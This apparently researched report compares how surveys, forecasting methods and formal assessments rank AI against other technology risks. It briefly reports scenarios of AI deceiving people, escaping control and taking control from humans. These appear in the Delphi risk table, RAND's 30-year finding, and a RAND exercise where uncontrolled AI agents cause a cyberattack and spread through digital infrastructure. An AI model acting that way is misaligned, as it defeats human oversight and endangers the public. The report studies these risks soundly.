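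*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI meets all three conditions. It met the condition of wide use most recently. Fewer than 6% of American firms reported using AI-related technologies in 2018, according to research cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The French survey described earlier found far wider use by 2026, but it covers another country and a narrower set of tools, so the two results don't establish a trend. Still, it is hard to deny that AI has come into wide use since 2018.

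Engineered biology is less clearly a general-purpose technology. The OECD describes synthetic biology as a foundational platform for products in health, agriculture, industry and environmental work. Those are large parts of the economy, but banks and law firms have no obvious use for it. It seems fair to call engineered biology general-purpose within the sectors that work with living things or the materials they can make.

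Quantum computing doesn't qualify yet. *Mind the gaps* (2025) says broadly useful quantum computers are difficult to build, and predicts that applications will grow gradually as machines progress from about a million reliable operations to a billion and then a trillion. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) says the full range of uses is unknown, but recommends that governments and companies switch quickly to quantum-safe encryption. Even a machine with only one important use could affect every sector if that use were breaking the encryption they all share.

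### The National Research Council's reports

The Pentagon's research office and the Defense Intelligence Agency asked the National Research Council for help because they feared being surprised by an enemy's use of commercial technology. The council's committee produced two reports between 2009 and 2010 on how to build a forecasting system, so the reports do not rank technologies.

The first report has a list of ten questions for judging disruptive influence. For example, a forecaster can ask whether a technology offers a capability at a level nobody had before, grows out of seemingly unrelated fields, or requires users to change their behaviour significantly. The questions have no weights and no pass mark. The committee also sorted disruptive technologies into six types:

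| Type | What it does | The committee's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Makes new technologies possible | Transistor, gene splicing |
| Catalyst | Speeds up other technologies | Cloud computing, DNA copying by PCR |
| Morpher | Combines with another technology to create new ones | Wireless, microprocessors |
| Enhancer | Improves an existing technology past a critical threshold | Fuel cells, lithium-ion batteries |
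| Superseder | Replaces an existing technology with a better one | Jet engine, LCD displays |
| Breakthrough | Changes basic understanding or does what seemed impossible | Quantum computing, fusion power |

The committee thought every truly disruptive technology must belong to one of these types, but many seem to belong to several. For example, the transistor also superseded the vacuum tube, and AI could go in almost any row. The catalysts deserve the most attention in a comparison of risks, because a technology that speeds up others can make the others' risk ratings out of date.

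According to the committee, a technology often becomes disruptive because of how people combine or apply it. Many experts dismissed the personal computer as a fad until VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet, gave businesses a reason to buy one. An intercontinental missile needed a rocket and a nuclear warhead, but the guidance system made it effective. An assessor who watched each component separately could have missed both disruptions.

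The committee recommended tracking acceleration as well as speed, and watching for signs that a market is ready for change, such as an established technology that has stopped improving or products that are better and more expensive than most customers need. It also considered failures such as the Segway scooter, which journalists and investors expected to transform personal transport, but most people preferred to walk or cycle. The committee conceded that most forecasting methods struggle to predict such failures.

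A checklist drawn mainly from successes has a serious problem, because forecasters also need to know how often failures would have passed it. Suppose 8 out of 10 disruptive technologies accelerated before they took off, but 100 out of 1,000 technologies that came to nothing also accelerated. Acceleration would look like an excellent sign in hindsight, yet only 8 of the 108 accelerating technologies, about 7%, would turn out to be disruptive.

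The National Research Council advised setting priorities based on potential impact and lead time, the interval between the warning and the event. It suggested low alarm thresholds for high-impact signals and high thresholds for the rest. The low thresholds produce more false alarms about the worst outcomes, which seems acceptable if checking an alarm takes few resources.

The committee had planned to evaluate an online forecasting system called Signtific in its second report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010). It found the system's output of no use for forecasting disruptive technologies, because the data lacked detail and didn't record which regions or cultures the ideas came from. The committee instead held a workshop in November 2009 and concluded that forecasters should begin with stories about disruptive events and work backwards to the technologies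 that would make them possible. It also concluded that they should concentrate on "wildcards", innovations with a low or unknown chance of success but an enormous impact.

In one of the committee's stories, a disgruntled researcher in the American Midwest designs and releases herbicide-resistant weeds. A forecaster could work backwards from the ruined crops to the skills and equipment the researcher would need, then watch for these to become cheaper. The workshop's participants didn't think it critical to predict exactly when a disruption would happen, as long as forecasters understood the paths that could lead to it.

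Stories can draw attention to dangers that officials would otherwise dismiss. The committee pointed out that intelligence analysts and a novelist had both imagined airliners as weapons before September 2001, but nobody had a system for tracking the early signs. However, a good story feels more likely than it is. Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but can only lower its probability. One participant advised against investing in any technology that hadn't appeared on Star Trek, which would favour technologies that suit television drama. The committee's method is useful for finding risks, but someone still has to estimate their likelihood separately.

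### Canada's survey of disruptions

A survey can compare many disruptions on the same scale. *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, lists 35 possible disruptions identified through published research, interviews and workshops. About 500 officials, foresight experts and other stakeholders rated the likelihood and impact of each on scales of 1 to 5, and estimated how soon it could occur, from one year to ten or more.

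The table shows the ten disruptions with the highest combined scores. *Misinformation, ecosystem collapse headline assessment of Canada's disruption risks* (Beer, 2024) gives the timing of the first, and the news outlet KION lists the others.

| Rank | Disruption | Years away | In the top ten for likelihood | In the top ten for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3–5 | Yes | Yes |
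| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | Yes | No |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 | No | Yes |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 | Yes | No |
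| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 | No | Yes |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 | No | Yes |

AI is central to the first item, in which a flood of content from people and machines makes it almost impossible to know what is real. In the sixth, as Policy Horizons Canada defined it, AI develops rapidly, its use becomes pervasive, society can't keep up, and people don't widely understand where and how others are using it. This is milder than the item's name, which suggests machines escaping control. It describes the driver of a risk more than a disaster, which probably helps explain why respondents thought it likely but left it out of the ten highest impacts.

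The survey also divides AI's impact among several items, since AI contributes to misinformation and can help with cyberattacks, both of which did make the impact list. The survey therefore doesn't show that respondents thought AI less disruptive than scarce resources or a collapsing health service. AI might have ranked higher if Policy Horizons had merged the AI-related items, and lower if it had split them further.

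Comparisons with other technologies are even harder. "Homemade bioweapons go viral" was among the 35 items but missed the top ten, and none of the items covered quantum computing. World war ranked highest for impact but was rated too unlikely to make the combined list.

All 35 disruptions had average dates more than two but less than ten years away. This may be partly an effect of averaging. If half the respondents expect something in two years and half expect it in ten, the average is six, the same as if everyone had said six. The spread of answers would be more useful to a planner than the average.

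Policy Horizons staff picked out eight disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the survey scores implied, including the failure of antibiotics and a civil war in the United States. They argued that people may rate a high-impact event as unlikely because it is too hard to imagine. The correction is sensible, although it depends on a small team's judgement.

For each of seven preselected disruptions, respondents also chose two others that it would make more likely. Six disruptions were closely linked, including AI running wild, cyberattacks and the breakdown of democracy. Policy Horizons inferred that the linked disruptions were more probable than their scores indicated. That doesn't necessarily follow, because respondents may have already allowed for the links when they rated likelihood. They also had to choose two consequences even if they thought the links were weak.

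### The CD index

The CD index measures disruption using citations instead of opinions. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017 for patents, and researchers now use it for scientific papers too. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later papers should cite the discovery without citing what came before it, but if it builds on earlier work, they should cite both.

In a simple form, the index is

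CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the discovery but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the discovery. The result ranges from −1, for work that purely consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that purely displaces it.

Suppose ten later papers cite a discovery, its references or both. If five cite only the discovery, two cite both and three cite only the references, the index is (5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If instead one cites only the discovery, six cite both and three cite only the references, the index is (1 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

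An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which underlies much of modern computational chemistry, both led to Nobel Prizes. The first scores 0.62, but the second scores −0.22 because it built on earlier theorems that people still cite.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They counted citations in the five years after publication and found that average scores fell steeply in every broad field. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because a growing number of other works consolidated existing knowledge.

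In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the data. Some papers have no references in the databases, usually because the records are incomplete. Later citations to the missing references can't be counted, so B and R are both zero, and any such paper that is itself cited gets the maximum score of 1. Records without references are more common for older papers.

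Suppose, for example, that properly recorded papers average 0.05 every year. If 30% of an early year's papers have no recorded references and so score 1, that year's average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34. If the share later drops to 5%, the average falls to about 0.10, although research hasn't become any less disruptive. Holst and colleagues concluded that incomplete records explain the reported decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they exclude papers without recorded references. The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and it would be unwise to cite the original figures as proof that technology is becoming less disruptive.

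Better data still wouldn't make the index a guide to future risk. A paper published this year has almost no citations, and a five-year score comes too late for a technology that changes within months. Citations also reflect what researchers find useful, which has little to do with harm. The Irish Republican Army made bombs from agricultural fertiliser in the 1970s, which the National Research Council cites as an example of old technology becoming disruptive when new groups use it. An index would have missed this case because there was no disruptive paper to detect.

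### Does disruptive mean dangerous?

A technology can have high disruptive potential but cause little harm, or the reverse. Disruption can still add to the danger, because a technology that spreads across the economy creates more ways for things to go wrong, and people may abandon older systems they could have fallen back on.

Digital photography was highly disruptive but did modest harm. It destroyed most of the market for film, and Kodak, which had employed about 145,000 people at its peak, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. Many people lost their jobs, and phone cameras have made some kinds of abuse easier, but the damage was mostly commercial and required no emergency planning.

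Building viruses from synthetic DNA is a much narrower technology. Few laboratories do it, and most industries barely depend on it. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 using DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious danger to people, but smallpox killed about 300 million in the twentieth century. If someone used similar methods to make and release a virus comparable to smallpox, the harm could be extreme even though the technology had displaced no product or profession.

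Assessors should rate severity separately from breadth and market displacement. Otherwise, a watch list of disruptive technologies will include ones like the digital camera and could leave out virus synthesis.

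## Where expert surveys rank AI among technology risks

Recent surveys rank AI as a greater risk than quantum computing, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, but their results differ on how it compares with war, extreme weather or recession. In surveys conducted within six months of each other, AI ranked anywhere from 1st to 30th. Most of the difference comes from the questions and who answered them. The rankings are good evidence of what risk experts worry about, but they don't measure how soon AI will cause harm or how likely that is.

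### The World Economic Forum's three rankings

The *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of 1,302 people in the network of the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting. The survey ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. Respondents were a broad group of decision-makers rather than a panel of AI specialists. About 38% worked in business and 24% in academia, with most of the rest in government, civil society and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America.

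Respondents answered two kinds of question about 33 global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" means intended or unintended harm to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies from advances in AI. A separate entry for "frontier technologies" covers similar harm from advances such as quantum computing, biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

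| Period | Question | AI | Frontier technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Which one risk is most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale? | 8th (4% chose it) | 30th (under 1%) |
| Two years | How severe is each risk's likely impact, from 1 to 7? | 30th (average 3.50) | 33rd |
| Ten years | How severe is each risk's likely impact, from 1 to 7? | 5th (average 5.28) | 25th |

Frontier technologies ranked last on the two-year list and only eight places higher on the ten-year one. The survey splits the dangers of engineered biology among several entries, so this low ranking doesn't show that respondents considered them minor. It groups the deliberate or accidental release of a biological weapon with chemical and nuclear hazards, which rose from 28th to 20th. It also includes man-made pathogens under infectious diseases, which rose from 27th to 22nd.

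Quantum computing has a similar problem. When the World Economic Forum asked what frontier technologies would lead to, respondents most often named cyber insecurity, which was 8th in the ten-year ranking. The cyber score may therefore include some of their concern about quantum code-breaking. The report also cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of quantum experts saw at least an even chance that, within a decade, a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption in a day. An average for four very different technologies can't reflect that specific worry.

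### Why AI came 8th, 30th and 5th

AI's 8th place came from a different question, so it can't be compared with the other two rankings. Reading all three as a timeline would imply that AI is a top-ten danger in 2026, fades almost completely by 2028 and returns by 2036, which hardly anyone believes.

Asking people to pick the greatest risk favours one that a few of them fear intensely, while averaging severity scores favours one that nearly everyone finds fairly serious. Suppose 4 out of 100 people pick AI and score its severity 7, while the other 96 score it 3, giving an average of 3.16. If all 100 score pollution 4 but nobody picks it as the greatest risk, pollution ranks above AI by average severity but below it by number of votes.

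AI also reached 8th place with very few votes. About 52 of the 1,302 people (4%) chose it, while the risks in 11th to 17th place had about 2% each. If around 26 of those 52 people had chosen something else, AI would probably have dropped out of the top ten.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th over two years because respondents thought its risks were still distant or treated them as part of more immediate ones, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The second explanation is plausible because AI can worsen misinformation, armed conflict and cyber insecurity, which ranked 2nd, 5th and 6th. Someone worried about deepfakes might give misinformation a high score and then score AI only on the remaining harm.

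The difference between choosing one risk and scoring all 33 is a better explanation than overlap for why AI ranked so much higher in the one-choice question. Someone who can name only one risk has to choose between AI and misinformation, whereas someone scoring all 33 can give both a 7. If anything, overlap should have hurt AI more in the one-choice question, where AI came 8th.

The rise from 30th to 5th is more meaningful because both rankings used the same question. About half the respondents gave AI a severity score of 6 or 7 over ten years, compared with about a tenth over two years, so they expect its harms to get worse. AI was already 6th on the ten-year list in the previous edition, so this expectation is not new.

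In a second World Economic Forum survey, conducted between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI made the top five in 20 countries and came first in three. Frontier technologies came fourth in Australia. Both were near the bottom of the global list for a similar period.

### The actuaries' survey

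Insurance professionals also expect AI to matter more later. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) describes the 19th annual survey by two North American actuarial organisations. In January 2026, more than 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior people in insurance and finance chose from a list of 17 risks. They picked the one they expected to have the greatest impact on their own organisation in 2026, and the one they expected to have the greatest impact three or more years ahead.

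| Risk | 2026 | Three or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI | 8% | 27% |
| Unusual financial volatility | 25% | 17% |
| Extreme weather events | 14% | 10% |
| Long-term climate change | 0% | 10% |
| Cyber events | 8% | 6% |
| Tariffs, sanctions and similar economic shifts | 19% | Not in the top five |

AI's later lead comes partly from people who chose a different type of risk for 2026. About 59% of those who chose a technological risk for the longer term had chosen another type for 2026, most often an economic or geopolitical one.

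The results vary a lot by employer. Among consultants, 35% chose AI for 2026 and 53% chose it for the longer term, compared with 6% and 19% at life insurers. At property and casualty insurers, which cover things like buildings and cars, AI was outside the top five for 2026. For the longer term, it tied for first with extreme weather, at 18% each.

Bean and Hall point out that consulting firms sell software and professional services, so they are likely to feel AI's effects early. A consultant may be thinking about losing clients to AI, and a property insurer about claims. The groups are also tiny. Judging by the percentages, about 17 consultants took part, so the rise from 35% to 53% would represent three people.

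Frontier technologies did not appear in the results for the top single risk because too few respondents, if any, chose them. They appeared only when respondents chose pairs of risks that would have the greatest impact together or in sequence. About four or five people (4%) named AI and frontier technologies as their first choice of pair. The most common pairs were AI with cyber events and AI with financial volatility, at 9% each. The figures for frontier technologies are too small to rank them, but they show that a question that allows only one choice can miss a technology that people fear mainly in combination with another.

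Climate change led the survey in 2022 and 2023, but no climate risk was in the top five in the 2026 results, which include responses from more than 350 people from the wider profession. Bean and Hall argue that respondents may no longer think of climate risk as "emerging" because insurers can now measure and model it better and have made it part of their routine risk management. In their view, its lower ranking doesn't necessarily mean it has become less important.

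This is a good reason to be careful with any list of emerging risks, because if better models lower a risk's rank, a high rank may partly mean that nobody knows how to model the risk yet, as with AI. As in Canada's survey of disruptions, the ranking also depends on how organisers divide the list. In the senior group, long-term climate change and extreme weather each got 10% for the longer term. Combined into one entry with the same votes, they would have had 20% and ranked second to AI.

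### Allianz's survey of business risks

AI's ranking rose most in the *Allianz Risk Barometer*, an annual survey of business risks. In October and November 2025, the insurer Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 people in 97 countries to choose an industry they knew well and name up to three of that industry's most important risks for the year ahead. Respondents included Allianz's customers, brokers and its own risk experts.

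AI rose from 10th to 2nd in the risk ranking in Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026). 32% of respondents chose it, compared with 42% for cyber incidents and 29% for business interruption. AI ranked second in every region except Europe, where it ranked third. Allianz attributes the rise to companies building AI into their core operations, which exposes them to operational failures, legal claims and reputational damage.

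Despite their concern about AI, nearly half of respondents thought it was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite. A manager may list AI as a top risk because the company uses it so much.

AI can rank 2nd here and 30th in the global survey because a faulty AI system could cost a company millions in legal claims without noticeably affecting the world economy. Allianz's respondents could also name only three risks each, so AI didn't need a high average score from everyone. As in the global survey, AI also contributes to other entries. It overlaps with cyber incidents, and respondents who chose "market developments", in 10th place, were wary of an AI investment bubble.

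### Probabilities from 272 AI experts

None of these surveys asked for a probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but only about AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

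The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, rating only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, an expert who thought severe harm most likely might give it 50 points, substantial harm 40 and catastrophic harm 10.

The levels had definitions for ten types of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. Substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

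The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

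| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and five remained above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

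The term "catastrophic" covers outcomes of very different sizes. Allianz notes that insured losses from natural catastrophes alone have reached $100 billion for six years in a row. An AI risk could pass the financial threshold over five years without causing close to a million deaths, so an expert could give inequality and unemployment a high score without expecting mass casualties.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that catastrophes are probably correlated, so the 18 estimates should not be combined as if they were for separate events. If each estimate were 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, for independent risks, but only 10% if all 18 described the same catastrophe. The survey did not ask for a combined probability.

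The estimates may also be too high. Experts who agree to take part in a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Participants also rated the areas they specialised in, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they generally used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to.

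Even within this study, the ranking changed with the question. People relying too heavily on AI or using it unsafely ranked 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity. The different questions may not fully explain the gap, because all the experts could choose any of the 24 concerns, while only self-identified specialists rated severity.

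### Comparing the surveys

The table shows how little the four surveys have in common beyond their subject.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Outlook period | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 leaders and experts in many fields | Likeliest global crisis; severity of every risk | 2026; two years; ten years | One of 33 risks |
| Bean and Hall | Over 100 senior people in insurance and finance | Greatest impact on their own organisation | 2026; three or more years ahead | One of 17 risks |
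| Allianz | 3,338 customers, brokers and risk experts | Up to three top risks in an industry | The year ahead | One business risk, separate from cyber incidents |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Probability of each level of harm | Five years, to 2030 | 24 separate risks, with no other technologies |

Averaging AI's positions across these surveys would be meaningless. Only the first two compare AI directly with frontier technologies, and respondents ranked AI higher in both. But both surveys combine quantum computing and biotechnology in one entry, so the results don't show whether respondents would have ranked AI above engineered viruses if the organisers had listed those viruses separately.

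The surveys agree that concern about AI is greater over longer outlook periods. This pattern does not measure velocity, and a big jump in the rankings does not mean a big increase in probability.

### Why a jump in rank measures neither velocity nor probability

AI's rank depends on every other risk in the list, so it can rise when nothing about AI has changed. In the Allianz survey, natural catastrophes fell to 5th place partly because the 2025 hurricane season was quieter, so any risk that overtook them did so partly for that reason.

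Ranks also make small differences look large. On the World Economic Forum's ten-year list, AI was 5th with an average severity of 5.28, and economic confrontation between countries was 19th with 4.57, so 14 places separated them but only 0.71 points. AI rose 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk, but biodiversity loss, which rose 24 places, had the largest increase in severity score.

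The scores don't measure speed, because respondents rated how bad the impact would be over two years and over ten, not when the harm would start or how quickly it would spread. Someone who expects AI to weaken institutions gradually and someone who expects a sudden disaster in 2034 could both give it a 3 for two years and a 6 for ten, though a government would need to prepare for the two very differently. Swiss Re's SONAR report at least separates the effects of AI by when insurers are likely to face them.

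A longer outlook period can also make a risk look worse even when its yearly chance is constant. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years and an 18% chance within ten. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey expected the vast majority of its 33 risks to become more severe over the longer period, and the extra time may be part of the reason.

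The share of people who choose a risk doesn't measure its probability either. The 27% of senior insurance and finance professionals who chose AI for the longer term could all have thought it had only a 5% chance of harming their firms, provided they expected the damage to be large enough. AI's rise from 10th to 2nd in the Allianz survey measures how quickly opinion changed in a year. It might have changed because AI became more dangerous, because companies adopted more of it, or because people heard more about it.

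### Do surveys only measure attention?

A sceptic could go further and argue, with good evidence, that these surveys mostly record what has been in the news. In the actuaries' surveys, the share of all respondents naming financial volatility as the top current risk rose from 12% at the start of 2025 to 36% by the middle of that year, then fell to 25% by January 2026. A long-term danger is unlikely to triple and then shrink by almost a third within a year. Economic confrontation also rose eight places to first on the World Economic Forum's two-year list after a year of disputes over tariffs.

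News can be a good reason for survey respondents to change their minds. Tariffs made trade less predictable, for example, and risk managers needed to take that into account. The objection that respondents are reacting to headlines is stronger for the longer outlook periods, because this year's headlines are a weak guide to the next decade. It is also hard to dismiss for AI, since almost everyone answering these surveys had been reading about it for three years.

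Surveys of attention are still useful if people treat them as measures of attention. They help predict which risks boards will discuss and pay to reduce, and they can reveal what a group is neglecting. A property insurer might learn something from asking why consultants are so much more worried about AI. Results that last several years are more informative than a single jump, which one year's news could more easily explain. Some form of disruptive technology has been among the actuaries' top three emerging risks since 2023.

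The Delphi study also gives probabilities with definitions and a date, so researchers can check them against events in a way they can't check a severity score of 5.28. In 2030, they will be able to see whether any of the 24 risks caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, although they may disagree about the less tangible harms.

### AI risk in company reports

Company reports offer a different kind of evidence from surveys because directors write them for shareholders and regulators, not researchers. British company law requires the annual report to describe the principal risks the company faces. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examined 9,821 reports published by 1,362 listed British companies between 2020 and early 2026.

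They searched for passages containing AI-related terms, then used a language model to sort the passages by whether they described a use of AI, a risk, a supplier or an actual harm. They checked the results against human labels on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. Only one person labelled the passages, so the true accuracy is less certain than these figures suggest.

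The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The biggest increase came in 2024, when it rose from 9.8% to 30.4%. These reports, for which directors are accountable, support the surveys' finding that concern about AI has grown quickly.

Most of the passages gave little detail. Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive if it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, a company might say it had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with EU law by a given date. Only 4.3% of all reports in 2025 met this standard. Far more named an area of concern, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm would occur or what the company was doing about it.

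Many companies now name AI as a risk without showing that they have analysed it, which supports part of the sceptic's case. But it would be unfair to conclude that they are only paying lip service to the risk. The share of reports with substantive disclosures was just 0.3% in 2020, and has since grown about as fast in proportion as the share mentioning AI risk at all. Firms may also keep details private for fear of lawsuits or of alarming investors.

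In the reports, "AI risk" often means commercial risk. The most common category in 2025 was strategic or competitive risk, in 27.4% of reports, followed by cyber security in 25.7%. Only 2.7% mentioned national security. Losing ground to rivals that use AI better is a real business problem, but not one that would put AI on a government's list of emergencies.

Jaworski and Sutton stress that disclosing a risk is not the same as being exposed to it. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on London's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of those from its market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. About 55% of reports from data infrastructure companies described using AI, but only 10% mentioned it as a risk. These estimates are rough because there were only 20 such reports. Still, companies that run data centres seem unlikely to be so much safer from AI than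 banks, and a survey of their directors might overlook the same risk.

The reports rarely describe actual harm. The language model flagged nine passages in seven reports, but a manual check found that only five, from four reports, described incidents that AI had caused. Companies have little reason to publicise such failures in a document for investors, so researchers counting them need court filings, regulators' records and incident databases.

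## How formal assessments compare AI with other technologies

Formal assessments rely more on evidence about each risk than on opinion polls. RAND, an American research institute, compared AI with five other catastrophic risks in 2024. It expected the risk from AI to grow over the next decade but didn't estimate by how much. Hardly any assessments put AI, engineered biology, quantum code-breaking and solar geoengineering on the same scale. These technologies are dangerous in such different ways that a single ranking would mislead, and AI is already speeding up work on some of the others.

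### RAND's 2024 assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or end civilisation worldwide within the next 30 years. They commissioned RAND, which released *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) at the end of October 2024.

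The act refers to "emerging technologies" in general. Willis and colleagues narrowed this to AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. Quantum computing has no chapter, and geoengineering appears mainly as a possible remedy for climate change. The assessment therefore compares AI with nuclear war and asteroids more directly than with other new technologies.

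For each hazard, the team reviewed unclassified research and asked how a catastrophe could happen, what it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but stopped society from functioning could count as a catastrophe.

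| Hazard | Expected change in the next decade | Evidence on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Deeply uncertain |
| Nuclear war | Increasing | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | Increasing | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C |
| Pandemics | Increasing | Strong evidence that natural ones will increase, little on engineered ones |
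| Asteroids and comets | Constant or decreasing | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant | A supereruption about every 15,000 years |

The last two rows convert to a 30-year probability of about 0.2% for a supereruption and about three in a million for a 3 km impact. These are the only two hazards for which Willis and colleagues think the evidence is good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely. They chose not to compare all six by probability because the evidence for the other four is thin and comes from very different kinds of research.

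The assessment is somewhat inconsistent on AI. Its table of trends marks the risk as increasing, but the text beside it says the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence. The most sensible reading is that the risk is expected to grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but by an unknown amount. The assessment also hedges on pandemics, since better vaccines and detection may offset the growing hazard.

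### Why RAND found AI so uncertain

Willis and colleagues call AI "deeply uncertain", which means that analysts can't agree on a model of how events will unfold, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Unlike a bomb or a virus, AI has no physical effect of its own. The researchers compare it to pouring petrol on a fire because it mostly makes other risks worse.

To estimate the risk from AI, an assessor has to know how large the other risks are. Suppose everyone agreed that AI raises the chance of nuclear war this century by a tenth in relative terms. AI would add eight percentage points if the chance without it is 80%, but almost nothing if that chance is close to zero. Assessors who disagree about the chance of nuclear war would therefore disagree about how much risk AI adds, even if they agree about its relative effect.

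AI could also reduce some risks, for example by helping to detect a new disease, and much depends on laws that governments haven't written yet. Surveys of AI researchers don't resolve this uncertainty. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. In a similar 2019 survey, the median was 2%. Willis and colleagues treat these figures as a record of what researchers believe, which seems right.

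Some of their other conclusions are harder to defend. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from people within 30 years, and inadequate evidence that AI's effects on other risks would lead to a global catastrophe in that time, but a lack of evidence isn't a reason to expect safety. They also left AI out of their advice on response and recovery because it could go wrong in too many unknown ways. But a government could prepare for the likely effects, such as a long power cut, without knowing which AI failure would cause them.

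RAND has since done some of this work. A later RAND report describes a crisis exercise in which players advise the president after a cyber attack. About a week into the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. An exercise like this can reveal whether officials would know what to do, but it can't show that such an attack is likely.

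Other parts of the assessment are also out of date. AI models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Willis and colleagues had listed among the steps towards managing the risk. The case that nuclear risk is increasing has become stronger, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

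### RAND's method for a single technology

The US Department of Homeland Security also commissioned a series of shorter RAND reports, each on one technology. They begin by asking how available the technology will be, based on five factors. NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary by an American standards body, lists them:

- how mature the science and technology are;
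- use cases, demand and market forces;
- resources;
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory obstacles;
- how easily people can get access.

The researchers then describe scenarios in terms of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* describes a report on drone swarms that does this for the next three years, for three to five years ahead and for five to ten. The report calls drones both a current and a growing threat. These periods are more informative than a single date because the same technology can pose a different risk in each.

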